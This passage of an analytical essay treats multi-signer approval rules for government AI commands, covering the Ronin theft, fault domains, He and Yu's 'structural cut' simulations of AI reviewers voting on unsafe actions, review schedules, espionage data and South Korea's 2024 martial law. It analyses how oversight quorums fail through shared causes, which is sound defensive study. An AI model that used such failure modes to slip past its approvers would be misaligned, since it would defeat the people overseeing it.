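The two official accounts agree on the keys but differ in emphasis. An update to Ronin's first alert, two days after the announcement, called the small number of validators the root cause. The later account says the company fixed the vulnerability by adding validators, with 11 in place, a target of 21 within three months and more than 100 in the long run. More validators would help if different organizations ran them on separate systems, but would have done little good if Sky Mavis had run most of the new ones or kept permission to sign for them. The later account also says the Sky Mavis team discovered the theft, and doesn't mention the user whose failed withdrawal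 alerted the team.

Ronin is well known because its safeguard failed, so the case can't show how often such failures happen. But the same failure could happen among officials. An overworked official might let a colleague's office approve routine commands for her, the arrangement might stay in place after she no longer needs it, and an attacker might later find it. The list of signers would still show nine independent people. The FBI attributed the Ronin theft to Lazarus Group, a North Korean-backed hacking team with the patience and money to look for such an arrangement. A government should expect the same from anyone who tries to take over its AI systems.

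### Guards who rely on one another

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many people wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argued that more guards could make the facilities less secure.

Adding guards may not improve security, because a new guard might be working for the thieves. If each guard has a 1% chance of being an insider, the chance of at least one insider is 9.6% with ten guards and 18% with twenty. An insider with a weapon and knowledge of the defenses can undermine all the other guards, so he is a common cause of failure. Guards may watch less carefully when they know others are watching. Extra guards can also create overconfidence in managers, who may then take risks they would otherwise have avoided.

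An m-of-n rule weakens Sagan's argument about insiders, which is strongest where one guard can do great harm alone, as with a threshold of one. If a government with p = 5% goes from 4-of-7 to 5-of-9, the chance that an attacker captures at least one signer rises from 30% to 37%, but the attacker now has to capture five instead of four. A captured signer can still make the others easier to capture, for instance by telling the plotters how her colleagues check a command or by vouching for a forged one. The binomial formula leaves out this effect.

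Shirking, where each official reads commands less carefully because others are also checking, is harder to dismiss. Moving from 4-of-7 to 5-of-9 cuts wrongful authorization from 0.019% to 0.003% if p stays at 5%, but the improvement disappears if shirking raises p to 7.2%. Lockout would still be rarer, so the larger group might be worth having. The Bybit signers, who approved a disguised transfer without checking the full details on their devices, could be an example of shirking, but nobody knows whether any of them would have been more careful alone.

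Overconfidence would have to be much greater to cancel the benefit. The change to 5-of-9 makes a wrongful command about six times less likely to get through, so the government would have to give the AI system roughly six times as much destructive power to bring the expected harm back to its old level. That is possible, because a legislature might refuse to let any AI system command a large force until someone assures it that nine people have to agree.

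There is also evidence that people can check one another well. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight operations on American aircraft carriers, where several people follow the same activity and can step in when someone makes a mistake. The crews have few serious accidents for such dangerous work, and this overlap seems to be one reason. But they practice constantly and see the results of their mistakes quickly. Signers for a rarely used command would get little practice and might not learn for months that they had approved the wrong thing.

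Sagan's guards resemble officials more than pumps or servers do, because guards and officials both face people trying to get past them. But Sagan relied on organizational theory and historical cases, and did not measure how much guards' attention falls when another guard is added. A government could measure part of this effect by sending false commands in drills and comparing how often signers catch them alone and in groups. Such drills would cover deception and carelessness, but they could not ethically include a real threat to an official's family, and an official who knows the threat is staged may behave differently.

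## How should signers who share an employer, a system or a source be counted?

A fault domain is a group of signers who can all fail from one cause. An employer can threaten its whole staff with dismissal. A hacker who takes over an email system can deceive everyone who uses it. A forged intelligence report can mislead officials in every agency that relies on it. Most officials belong to several domains. A judge and a general, for example, have different employers but may carry the same model of phone.

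Once designers know the domains, they should look at how many separate causes it takes to obtain m approvals. For Bybit's wallet, one cause was enough, because every signer reviewed transactions on the same web page.

### Counting causes instead of people

He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, turn this question into a calculation. They have in mind groups of AI agents that vote on risky changes to computer systems, such as deleting a copy of a database, though their theory also allows for human voters. The calculation has three steps:

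1. List the faults to guard against, including each voter's own private mistakes.
2. For each fault, list the voters it can reach. Those voters are its fault domain.
3. Find the smallest number of faults whose domains together contain enough voters to authorize an action. He and Yu call this number the structural cut.

Suppose three of the seven officials work for the defense ministry, two for the interior ministry and two for the justice ministry. If an attacker had to compromise each official separately, defeating a 4-of-7 rule would take four compromises. If capturing a ministry captures all its signers, two are enough, because the defense ministry supplies three approvals and any other official supplies the fourth. If four of the seven also approve commands on the same faulty device, that one fault is enough.

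He and Yu prove several results about the cut:

- **Any number of voters can depend on one cause.** If a hundred officials all rely on the same report, a forger needs to fake only that report, even under a 90-of-100 rule.
- **Adding voters without changing m never raises the cut.** Any m signers who could authorize a command before can still do so, and the same causes still reach them. An incorruptible eighth official does nothing to repair a weak 4-of-7 rule that becomes 4-of-8.
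- **The cut is at least m divided by the size of the largest domain, rounded up, and never more than m.** For a 4-of-7 rule, it is at least two if no cause reaches more than three officials.

The bound from the largest domain is useful because it doesn't require a full map of who shares what. Finding the exact cut can be very slow for large groups with many overlapping domains, but a computer can check every combination for seven officials and a dozen causes almost instantly.

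The cut is the smallest number of causes that together could reach enough signers to approve a command. A cause can reach a signer without fooling her. For example, seven officials might all read a forged report and only three believe it. An attacker may therefore need more causes than the cut, but never fewer, provided that every approval of a wrongful command traces back to a listed cause and the list includes every signer each cause can reach. Both conditions are hard to check when the signers are people.

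He and Yu also simulated three reviewers voting on unsafe actions after one source of evidence had become corrupt. The table gives the share of unsafe actions the group approved.

| Reviewers | 2-of-3 | 3-of-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Same AI model, shared evidence | 97.3% | 74.4% |
| Different AI models, shared evidence | 96.8% | 72.7% |
| Same AI model, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Different AI models, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% |

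These are simulations, and no real AI model took part. He and Yu chose the probability that corrupt evidence misleads a reviewer who sees it, and drew the votes at random. The results show what follows from the theory and do not test whether real reviewers behave this way. He and Yu designed 120 tasks for such a test but report no results from it. Their list of faults also omits flaws shared by all copies of a model. Adding one would reduce the cut for three copies of the same model to one, however separate their evidence, so the good figure in the third row depends on that omission.

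In simulations of a 3-of-5 rule, a fault that reached two reviewers led to an unsafe approval in 11.6% of cases, because only one of the other three had to make a mistake. A fault that reached one reviewer did so in 0.2% of cases. Under a 4-of-7 rule, a fault that reached all seven reviewers led to an unsafe approval in all 450 simulated cases, and a fault that reached one did so once.

Under the 2-of-3 rule, disagreement rose from about 26% with shared evidence to 91% with separate evidence. This suggests that officials should treat a refusal as information even when a command has enough approvals. If four officials approve an order and three who checked other sources refuse, someone should find out why before the system acts, if there is time.

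### Listing who can fail together

Cryptographers had an older way to describe unequal groups. In *Player simulation and general adversary structures in perfect multiparty computation* (2000), Martin Hirt and Ueli Maurer studied people who want to calculate something together without trusting one another. Earlier work had assumed a limit on how many of them an adversary could corrupt. Hirt and Maurer replaced that limit with an adversary structure, a list of groups from which the adversary picks one to corrupt. They proved that if corrupt players only spy, a perfectly secure calculation is possible exactly when no two groups on the list together include everyone. If corrupt players also cheat, it is possible exactly when no three groups together include everyone.

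A designer can list the groups of signers an attacker might capture and, separately, the groups that might be absent together. Some approval rule can block every capturable group and still let lawful commands through during every listed absence exactly when no capturable group and absent group together include all the signers. If two such groups did include everyone, the signers left to approve a lawful command would all belong to the capturable group, so an attacker who captured that group could approve commands too. Otherwise, the designer can accept any set of signers that does not lie entirely inside a capturable group.

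*Secure message transmission in the presence of a fully generalised adversary* (2015) gives the example of an adversary who can control wires 1, 2 and 3, or wires 1, 2 and 4, or wires 1 and 5. If the wires are five signers, a plain threshold has to be four, because an attacker can capture three signers at once. Any two absences then block a lawful command. A rule based on the listed groups can accept fewer approvals. Signers 3 and 4 are enough together because no group contains both, and so is signer 5 with 2, 3 or 4. This rule still works if all the members of any one group are absent, even a group of three.

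Lists grow quickly with the number of signers. In *Efficient General-Adversary Multi-Party Computation*, Hirt and Tschudi (2013) expect a list for 25 players to have about a million entries, which slows the cryptographic calculations. They add that lists describe real situations better than thresholds do mainly when the group is small. Nine officials have only 512 possible subsets, and most of those will never matter.

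### Nine signers in three agencies

Suppose nine officials work for three agencies, three at each. An attacker who attempts a wrongful command has a 4% chance of capturing all the signers at a given agency together, perhaps by winning over its head. Otherwise, the attacker has a separate 1% chance of capturing each of its signers. What happens at one agency does not affect the others. Each official's total chance of capture is 4% + 96% × 1% = 4.96%, almost the same as for the seven officials.

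If the nine officials were independent, a 6-of-9 rule would let through about one wrongful command in a million. With the officials grouped into agencies, it lets through 0.47%, more than 4,000 times as many. Nearly all of these get through because the attacker takes over at least two agencies, which happens in 0.467% of attempts and yields the six approvals needed.

A rule that requires two approvals from each agency also needs six approvals. The attacker has a 4.03% chance of obtaining two in a given agency (the 4% chance of a takeover plus a small chance of capturing two people separately). The chance of doing so in all three agencies is 0.0403³, or 0.0065%, which is about 70 times lower than under the flat rule.

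The group rule locks out lawful commands more often than the flat rule. Suppose each official is absent 10% of the time, independently of the others. The flat rule locks out a lawful command if four or more of the nine are absent, which happens 0.83% of the time. The group rule locks one out if two or more members of any one agency are absent. Each agency has at least two members available 97.2% of the time, so all three do 91.8% of the time, and the probability of lockout is 8.2%. The group rule causes less total harm only if R is above about 16.

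There are other ways to use the agencies, and the two rules above are not the best ones for a moderate R.

| Rule | Structural cut | Wrongful authorization | Lockout | Total harm if R = 10 | Total harm if R = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any five | 2 | 0.48% | 0.09% | 4.92 | 483 |
| Any six | 2 | 0.47% | 0.83% | 5.51 | 468 |
| Any seven | 3 | 0.020% | 5.3% | 5.50 | 25.4 |
| Any six, with at least one from each agency | 3 | 0.020% | 0.99% | 1.20 | 21.3 |
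| One from each agency | 3 | 0.032% | 0.30% | 0.62 | 32.5 |
| Two from each agency | 3 | 0.0065% | 8.2% | 8.23 | 14.7 |

The probability of wrongful authorization is close to 0.5% under both rules with a cut of two and at most 0.032% under the four with a cut of three. Raising the flat threshold from five to six barely reduces this probability, because two agencies together still have enough signers to approve a command. A threshold of seven reduces it greatly, because approval then needs signers from at least three agencies.

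If nine officials come from three agencies, three from each, a rule requiring any seven approvals and a rule requiring one from each agency both withstand the capture of any two whole agencies and the absence of any two officials. Three absences always block a lawful command under the 7-of-9 rule, but they block it under the one-per-agency rule only if all three absent officials belong to the same agency, which is true of three of the 84 possible trios. A rule requiring three approvals can therefore have a much lower lockout probability than one requiring seven, with nearly the same protection.

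Adding a fourth agency makes the flat rule worse, as He and Yu's result would suggest. If any six of twelve officials can authorize a command, an attacker still needs only two agencies but can choose from six pairs instead of three. The probability of wrongful authorization rises from 0.47% to 0.91%.

### What the agencies can block

Every group rule in the table gives each agency a veto. This matters little if officials are absent independently, but a whole agency can also stop responding at once because of a strike, a network failure, or plotters who have turned the agency's head against the government.

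Suppose each agency is entirely unreachable 4% of the time, and when it is reachable, each of its members is absent 6.25% of the time. Each official is still absent 10% of the time overall. The probability of lockout is now 1.0% with any five approvals, 4.1% with any six, 11.6% with one from each agency and 14.5% with two from each. If R is 10, requiring one from each agency causes 11.9 units of harm, while accepting any five causes 5.9. Requiring one from each agency causes less harm than accepting any five only if R is above about 23.

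A designer needs to know whether an agency is easier to capture or to silence. A ministry whose staff obey its head without question may be easy to capture and easy to silence. A court is probably hard to capture whole, but it may take a long time to answer, and that delay would matter much more for urgent commands than for ones that can wait.

### Domains that cross each other

Officials can be grouped by more than their agency. *Consensus Beyond Thresholds* (2020) argues that thresholds are not enough for computer networks because attacks and faults are often coordinated. It cites an example from the cryptographer Christian Cachin in which the computers differ by both location and operating system. A security hole in one operating system affects every machine running it, and a power cut affects every machine in the same place.

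Senn and Cachin (2025), in *Asymmetric Grid Quorum Systems for Heterogeneous Processes*, arrange such computers in a grid. One of their examples has four operating systems and seven countries, with one computer for each combination, or 28 in all. Participants may disagree about which shared feature will cause the next large failure, so each one chooses a feature and gets a rule that protects against failures linked to it. A participant who chooses operating systems can tolerate the failure of all seven computers on one system and one computer on each of the others. That is ten failures, while the usual threshold rule, which assumes that fewer than a third of the computers fail, tolerates nine. However, the grid rule does not tolerate some sets of nine failures, such as three computers on each of three systems.

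The choices are designed to be compatible, so participants don't have to agree on what will go wrong. Officials who share one weapon system can't each have their own rule, however, so a legislature would have to choose one for all of them.

Suppose the nine officials work in three buildings, and each building houses one signer from each agency. An attacker who seizes one building obtains an approval from every agency, so the rule that requires one from each agency, the best in the table for R = 10, has a cut of one. If the attacker has a 1% chance of seizing each building, wrongful authorization rises from 0.03% to about 3%. Both group rules that require six approvals have a cut of two, and the 7-of-9 rule still has a cut of three. Requiring a high total number of approvals protects against groupings that the designer did not think of, so it is useful even when the rule also counts agencies.

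### When the count is too high

He and Yu prove that finding another shared cause, or finding that a known cause reaches more voters, can lower the cut but never raise it. In one of their examples, two reviewers look up the same fact through different interfaces. The cut appears to be two until someone notices that both interfaces read from one database. A count based on an incomplete list of shared causes and the voters they reach is therefore either correct or too high.

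*Mathematical Analysis and Algorithms for Federated Byzantine Agreement Systems* (2019) groups computers by the organization that runs them, and assumes that different organizations misbehave independently. The nine-signer example makes the same assumption about agencies. This is better than assuming that individuals are independent, but it is still an independence assumption, and the calculation would not reveal that it was wrong. Suppose a single unnoticed event, such as a forged court ruling that all three agencies trust, captures all nine officials in one attempt in 200. Wrongful authorization is then 0.51% with two approvals from each agency and 0.97% with any six. The group rule's advantage falls from a factor of about 70 to less than two.

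He and Yu recommend treating unknown dependencies as shared. Applied strictly to officials, that advice always gives a cut of one, because they all live in the same country and read some of the same news. Somebody therefore has to decide which shared causes are serious enough to list, and people who want the rule to look strong will prefer a short list.

He and Yu acknowledge that the cut also does not account for probability. Three independent causes that each occur in half of all attempts happen together in 12.5% of them, far more often than a single cause that occurs once in a thousand attempts. A designer can use the cut to find weak rules quickly, but still needs estimates like those in the nine-signer example to choose between rules with the same cut.

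For a government, the most likely missing cause is a person. If one superior can dismiss all nine officials, the three agencies form a single fault domain. The cut is then one under every rule in the table, even unanimity, because all the officials fear the same superior. The superior's power to replace them with loyalists increases the risk. Dividing the officials among more agencies does not help if all the agency heads answer to the same president.

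Adding signers whom the superior cannot dismiss helps only if the rule requires approval from at least one of them. Suppose three legislators or judges replace the signers from one agency. The superior still controls six officials, so the cut of a 6-of-9 rule remains one, and the outsiders cannot stop a command that the other six approve. Requiring at least one approval from the outsiders, or any seven approvals, raises the cut to two. But the outsiders can then block every command by staying away together. This would matter most in a dispute between president and legislature, which is the kind of dispute that makes people want the rule.

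## How do deadlines and the passage of time change the probabilities?

The calculations so far have treated p and q as fixed for each official, but both depend on time. An official who can't be reached in five minutes may be easy to reach within a day, so q depends on how long a command can wait. A bribed official may stay bribed until somebody finds out, so p depends partly on how often anyone checks.

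### How long a command can wait

Suppose signers' answer times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 minutes. This is the usual model for a memoryless wait, meaning that however long a signer has already taken, she will take another 20 minutes on average. The chance that she hasn't answered after t minutes is e^(−t/20), so 5.0% of signers miss a one-hour deadline and 22.3% miss a half-hour deadline. The 10% in the seven-signer example corresponds to a deadline of about 46 minutes.

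The table puts these figures into the binomial formula. The last column keeps p at 5%.

| Deadline | Signers who miss it | Lockout, 3-of-7 | Lockout, 4-of-7 | Lockout, 5-of-7 | Best threshold if R = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 47% | 18.4% | 44.0% | 72.6% | 3 |
| 30 minutes | 22% | 0.77% | 4.8% | 19.0% | 3 |
| 60 minutes | 5.0% | 0.0006% | 0.019% | 0.37% | 4 |
| 90 minutes | 1.1% | 0.0000003% | 0.00005% | 0.005% | 5 |

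Cutting the deadline from an hour to half an hour makes each signer about 4.5 times as likely to miss it, but makes lockout under 4-of-7 about 250 times as likely, because a lockout requires four late signers. The best threshold rises from three to four at a deadline of about 31 minutes, and to five at about 65 minutes. A legislature that sets one threshold for all commands will therefore choose the wrong one for some of them, unless they are all equally urgent.

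Average answer times are a poor guide to this. The fourth of seven approvals arrives after 15 minutes on average, which makes a half-hour deadline look generous, yet one command in 21 misses it. (The seventh approval takes 52 minutes on average.)

A longer deadline could also help an attacker by allowing more time to find and threaten signers, but a hurried signer is probably easier to deceive. With a 4-of-7 rule and R = 10, extending the deadline from 30 minutes to an hour is worthwhile unless it raises the chance of capturing each official from 5% to more than about 11.8%.

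The exponential model is too optimistic about long waits, because a signer in a hospital or jail doesn't become more likely to answer as the hours pass. Suppose 5% of signers can't answer at all and the rest follow the exponential model. The probability of lockout under 4-of-7 is then 0.25% with a one-hour deadline, 13 times the figure in the table. A two-hour deadline reduces it to 0.023%, and no deadline gets it below 0.019%.

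### How long a capture can last

A captured signer is a hidden failure. Engineers have the same problem with emergency pumps, which can break while idle and stay broken until someone tests them. Argonne National Laboratory's *Unavailability Modeling and Analysis of Redundant Safety Systems* (1979) gives the average share of components that are broken at a random moment. If failures occur at a rate λ and tests take place at intervals of T, the share is

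1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT),

which is close to λT/2 when λT is small. The reason for the half is that a component that fails between two tests has, on average, been broken for half the interval by the time of the next one.

Suppose attackers capture each official at a rate of 2% a year, and nobody notices until the official's next security review. With reviews every five years, an average of 4.8% of officials are under attackers' control at any given time, close to the 5% in the running example. With yearly reviews, the average is 1.0%. If captures are independent and officials' review dates are random, switching from five-yearly to yearly reviews cuts the probability of wrongful authorization under 4-of-7 from 0.017% to 0.00003%, a factor of about 510.

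The dates matter too. Argonne calculated separate formulas for tests at random times, tests at evenly spaced times and tests of every component at nearly the same time. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides on safety equipment, explain that testing components at different times reduces the average chance that the system fails when it is needed. Applied to the seven officials, the schedules give:

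| Review schedule | Average wrongful authorization, 4-of-7 | Just before the riskiest review |
|---|---|---|
| Every five years, all on one day | 0.049% | 0.23% |
| Every five years, evenly spaced | 0.013% | 0.022% |

Reviewing everyone on the same day leaves a long stretch at the end in which nobody has had a review for years. An attacker who knows the date would wait for that stretch, so the last column gives the relevant figure. Spreading the reviews out cuts that figure by a factor of ten without adding any reviews.

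### Why a common cause erases most of the gain

Lundteigen and Rausand's approximation explains the factor of several hundred. If four hidden failures defeat a system of seven and everyone has a review at the same time, the average risk is about 35 × (λT)⁴ / 5, so reviewing five times as often divides it by 5⁴, or 625. The exact reduction is smaller because the approximation overstates the risk for long intervals. A shared cause needs to happen only once, so the risk from it is proportional to T, and reviewing five times as often divides that risk by only five.

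Suppose a tenth of each official's captures come from a cause that captures all seven at once, such as a blackmailer who obtains everyone's personnel files. The probability of wrongful authorization is then 0.51% with five-yearly reviews and 0.10% with yearly ones. This is a 5-fold improvement, compared with 510-fold if captures were independent. Even with yearly reviews, the probability is six times what five-yearly reviews would achieve under independence. In an example by Lundteigen and Rausand, a system needs two of its three components to work, and a tenth of failures are shared. Those shared failures cause about seven eighths of the risk.

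Reviews can also disappoint for other reasons:

- **They miss things.** If a yearly review overlooks half of the captured officials it examines, 2.9% of officials are captured at a random moment instead of 1.0%. Wrongful authorization is then about 70 times as likely as with perfect reviews.
- **They can't find a capture that hasn't happened yet.** A review may uncover a bribe, but not a forged message that arrives on the day. If each official also has a 1% chance of being fooled on the day, yearly reviews reduce the risk 66-fold instead of 510-fold.
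- **They can do harm.** Argonne's model includes tests that break the component. A review that collects an official's debts and affairs in one file may help a blackmailer. If each review gave attackers a 0.5% chance of capturing the official undetected, about 0.5% would be captured at any moment however often the reviews took place.

Tests also take equipment out of service, so Argonne looked for the best interval between tests instead of recommending constant testing. Suppose each review suspends an official for two weeks, at random times, on top of the usual 10% absence. The probability of lockout under 4-of-7 is then 0.35% with reviews every five years and 0.82% with yearly reviews. If R is 10 and captures are independent, yearly reviews do more harm than good (a total of 0.82 units, against 0.52 with reviews every five years). Yearly reviews are clearly worthwhile if R is 1,000, or if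 a tenth of captures come from a shared cause.

### Per command, per year or per crisis

A 2% chance of capture per year, a 5% chance per attempt and a 0.27% chance of lockout per command are not interchangeable. Putting the 2% straight into the binomial formula gives a 0.0005% chance of wrongful authorization under 4-of-7. With reviews every five years, the correct figure is 32 times as high, because an attacker can use captures left over from earlier years.

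Safety engineers choose the unit by how often a system has to act. According to Lundteigen and Rausand's *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, they use the probability that a system is in a failed state when needed if it rarely has to respond, and how frequently it fails if it responds often. The international standard IEC 61508 sets the boundary at one demand a year. Wrongful attempts would presumably fall below that boundary and routine lawful commands well above it. At ten lawful commands a year, a 0.27% chance of lockout per command means one lockout every 37 years on average.

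The cost ratio R is easy to get wrong for the same reason. If a successful wrongful command does 1,000 times as much harm as a blocked lawful one, someone who forgets the frequencies would set R to 1,000 and choose a threshold of five. With the frequencies used earlier (one wrongful attempt a decade and ten lawful commands a year), R is only 10 and the best threshold is four. Choosing five instead makes expected harm more than five times as large.

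An average over all commands can also hide a high risk of lockout for the ones that matter. Suppose officials are unavailable 10% of the time on ordinary days and 40% of the time in a crisis, and there are ten ordinary commands a year and one crisis command every 20 years. Under 4-of-7, the probability of lockout averages 0.42% per command but is 29% for the crisis command.

Multiplying such figures by the number of commands assumes that the commands are independent. If a crisis required ten commands, each with new absentees, at least one would almost certainly fail (97%). If the same officials were out of reach throughout, there would be a 29% chance that all ten failed and a 71% chance that none did. An attacker who can send a new forged message every week, with a 0.019% chance of success each time, has about a 1% chance of succeeding within a year. An attacker who depends on officials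 he has already bribed gains nothing by trying again.

### Should the threshold itself change over time?

Ray and Saraswathi's model of Bitcoin wallets is the main attempt to let the threshold vary with time. It builds on their fixed-threshold model, described earlier. If U is the chance that the owner has enough signatures and A the chance that the attacker does, the expected loss is

V × [(1 − U) + U × A / 2],

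where V is the value of the coins. Ray and Saraswathi assume that U = 1 − aτ²/2 and A = 1 − bτ²/2, where τ is the threshold as a fraction m/n. The constants a and b set how quickly a higher threshold shuts out the owner and the attacker. Setting the slope of the loss to zero gives abτ² = b − a, so the best threshold is

τ* = √((b − a) / (ab)).

(The appendix has an extra 2 in the denominator, which does not follow from the line before it.) A higher threshold helps only if it hinders the attacker more than the owner, that is, if b > a.

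Ray and Saraswathi plot the case a = 1 and b = 2.5, where the best threshold is 77%. At that threshold, the owner has a 70% chance of access, the attacker has a 25% chance, and the expected loss is 39% of the coins. With the same a and b, the formula for A gives the attacker a −25% chance when all signers must approve.

In the first version with time, the owner's chance and the attacker's chance both shrink at constant rates, as people lose keys and attackers lose their access. The threshold can change at set dates, which Bitcoin can enforce with time locks. In Ray and Saraswathi's example, a company's chief executive, finance chief and operations chief hold three keys. Any two can spend the money at first, any one can after a year, and the chairman alone can after five years. Ray and Saraswathi find that the best threshold falls from one stage to the next.

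If only the owner's access shrinks, the model's best threshold doesn't change, because the model multiplies the owner's chance by the same factor at every threshold. Losing keys therefore hurts a 1-of-5 rule as much as a 5-of-5 rule, whereas for real signers it would hurt the 5-of-5 rule far more. In the binomial model with R = 10, by contrast, the best threshold for the seven officials falls from four to three if each official's chance of being unavailable rises from 10% to 25% and the attacker doesn't change.

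In the second version, the attacker's chance grows, because each use of the keys exposes them a little more. Ray and Saraswathi conclude that the threshold should usually still fall, and should rise only if the attacker gains access much faster than the owner loses it. Their own formula doesn't support this. It makes the threshold in each stage depend on the average growth in the attacker's chance during that stage, and that average is always higher in a later stage, so the threshold should rise whenever the attacker's chance grows. For example, suppose a = 1, b = 2.5 and the owner's chance shrinks by about 10% a year. If the attacker's chance shrinks by 2% a year, the best threshold falls from 75% in the first five years to 69% in the next five. If it grows by 2% a year, the best threshold rises from 80% to 84%. The simulations in the paper covered growth only at rates faster than the owner's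 loss, so they could not reveal the problem.

The dynamic model also mixes units. It adds up V times the probability of loss over all future time, so it counts the same stolen coins repeatedly and the total is infinite at every threshold. The model still gives a finite best threshold because the infinite part is the same for every threshold, but the total is not a meaningful expected loss.

For a government, the relevant version of this idea is a threshold that drops when too few signers answer. This would help with urgent commands, but it would also help plotters who can wait. If 4-of-7 becomes 3-of-7 after an hour, an attacker who waits an hour faces a 3-of-7 rule, which is 19 times as likely to let a wrongful command through. Plotters could also detain signers to make sure the threshold drops. A safer design would let any remaining signer stop the countdown, though a captured signer could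 then stop it too.

The model treats 2-of-3 and 4-of-6 as the same rule, a simplification that matters more as time passes. The 4-of-6 rule locks out its owner less often than the 2-of-3 rule until about 22% of the keys are gone, and more often after that. A schedule that specifies only the fraction of signers required cannot account for this difference.

The second assumption is that the owner's chance and the attacker's chance are independent. When Ray and Saraswathi summarized the paper on the Delving Bitcoin forum, a reader objected that both are chances of breaking into the same system, so they are obviously related. Ray and Saraswathi agreed that "strictly speaking" the two are not independent, and said they had assumed independence for simplicity. They added that a factor that reduces the owner's chance could raise or lower the attacker's, and that correlation was an important subject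 for future work.

The size of the error depends on how often both sides have enough signatures. With a = 1 and b = 2.5, the best threshold is 76% if this overlap is as rare as the two curves allow and 89% if it is as common as they allow, compared with 77% under independence. Stolen keys make the overlap rarer, because the owner loses what the attacker gains, and copied keys make it more common. Eyal's separate categories for leaked and stolen keys, published four years earlier, already account for this difference. However, the forum reply said that the two knew of no earlier work on threshold signatures that had determined the best threshold statistically.

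## What would a model for government AI commands need to know?

To use these models for AI commands, a legislature would have to replace the round figures in the seven-signer example with estimates for real officials. Public records offer some evidence about every input, but nobody collected them for this purpose, and most measure something slightly different from the input itself.

### Capture: the record of spies

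The closest large public record that bears on p, the probability of capture, concerns espionage. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig 2017), a study for a Defense Department research center, used published sources to analyze 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offenses. Of the 67 who began in 1990 or later, 37 held a security clearance when they began, 29 did not, and one person's status is unclear.

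The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, reported that 4,243,937 people were eligible for access to classified information in October 2019 (*Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations*, 2020). If the number had been the same throughout the 26 years, 37 cases would mean that about one cleared person in three million starts spying each year.

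The earlier example of security reviews assumed that attackers capture 2% of officials a year, 60,000 times the rate of known cases. Known cases are only part of the total, but even if the authorities caught only one spy in a hundred, the assumed rate would still be 600 times too high.

However, the espionage rate averages over millions of people whom no recruiter ever approached, while plotters who wanted to command a government's AI system would concentrate on seven. Estimating p from espionage cases would require knowing how many people recruiters approached and how many refused. Refusals don't lead to trials, and although counterintelligence agencies presumably have some records of them, since people with clearances have to report foreign contacts, those records are not public.

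Herbig's data are more useful on how long captures last. Of the 48 recent offenders who passed on information, 34 continued for at least a year and 12 for at least five years. More frequent reviews might have stopped some of them sooner, but others knew how to get past a review. Benjamin Bishop, a contractor at US Pacific Command, hid his relationship with a Chinese student by changing her name to a masculine one on his disclosure forms. Ana Belen Montes, who became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top official on Cuba, reported to the Cubans for 17 years, and they had given her practice with polygraphs.

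A fellow graduate student recruited Montes. Of the 27 recent offenders who were recruited, foreign intelligence services recruited 16 and friends or relatives recruited 11. A captured signer may therefore be the attacker's best way to reach the next one.

Motives also determine which safeguards would help. Of the 50 recent offenders whose payments Herbig could establish, 34 got nothing (often because the authorities intercepted them first) and only three got $100,000 or more. An attacker's budget is therefore unlikely to be the main limit on p. Coercion was not the main motive of anyone who began after 1979. That is some reassurance about blackmail by foreign agents, but not about threats from a superior, who can end an official's career without breaking any law.

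### Removals from nuclear duty

The Defense Department's Personnel Reliability Program screens people who work with nuclear weapons and removes those it no longer trusts with them. In 1992 Congress's audit agency, GAO, reported that the program had permanently removed less than 4% of its people per year over the previous several years, for reasons that included substance abuse. The program's rules are in the department's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, amended 2022).

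The 4% annual removal rate is more useful for estimating q than p. Someone with a drinking problem may be easier to capture, but he has not necessarily been captured, so the rate doesn't support p = 5%. With seven signers, it implies a 25% chance that at least one has to leave in a given year. If it takes six months to appoint and clear a successor, the empty seats add about two percentage points to q. The program also encourages people under emotional or medical strain to step aside temporarily, which would lower p and raise q.

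Better figures on removals must exist inside the government. The released version of ODNI's report blacks out the share of clearance decisions in intelligence agencies that ended in denial or revocation. But in December 2025, GAO found that more than 60% of the clearance-vetting data it reviewed were not reliable, so even an analyst with full access might not be able to estimate removal rates much more accurately.

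### Who obeyed in South Korea

Plotters who want to use a government's AI systems are more likely to give officials an order than to work as spies do, alone or in small rings and mostly in secret, so the closest evidence comes from coups. On the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly and the National Election Commission. The Assembly demanded an end to martial law about two and a half hours later, and the troops withdrew.

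The most senior officers obeyed. The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026) reports that a Seoul court sentenced five of them to between nine and 18 years in prison: the army chief of staff and the heads of the counterintelligence, capital defense, special warfare and defense intelligence commands. Yoon has a life sentence for leading an insurrection. An appeals court is due to rule on his appeal in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea court reduces Yoon’s jail sentence in North Korea drone case*.

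If those five officers had been among seven signers, and had approved the deployment as readily as they carried it out, Yoon would have had enough approvals under either a 4-of-7 or a 5-of-7 rule.

Lower down, many officers refused or stalled. Won (2025), in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, describes several of them:

- Colonel Kim Moon-sang, whose approval the helicopters needed to cross Seoul's airspace, refused three times because nobody would clearly explain the purpose of the flight. He delayed them by 40 minutes, which gave lawmakers time to reach the Assembly.
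- Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, under orders to bring lawmakers out of the building, told his troops to wait on the far side of a bridge.
- Colonel Yoon Bi-na, legal director of the counterintelligence command, objected to seizing the election commission's servers. So did all six of her colleagues in the legal office.
- The legal director of the Army's 1st Corps advised that its orders were illegal, and the corps sent no troops. Other corps did.

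Compliance and refusal both came in clusters. All seven lawyers in one office objected, while the general in charge of their command received the longest sentence of the five. Shared training is a plausible reason, since a lawyer's job is to ask whether an order is legal. The lawyers may also have talked to one another, so their objections may not have been independent. In either case, a model should not treat the twelve people as independent draws with the same p.

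However, nobody can calculate a correlation from these accounts. The court's list contains only people who obeyed, Won's list contains mostly people who resisted, and neither includes the officers who received an order that night and did something unremarkable. Estimating rho would require a full list of who received which order and what they did.

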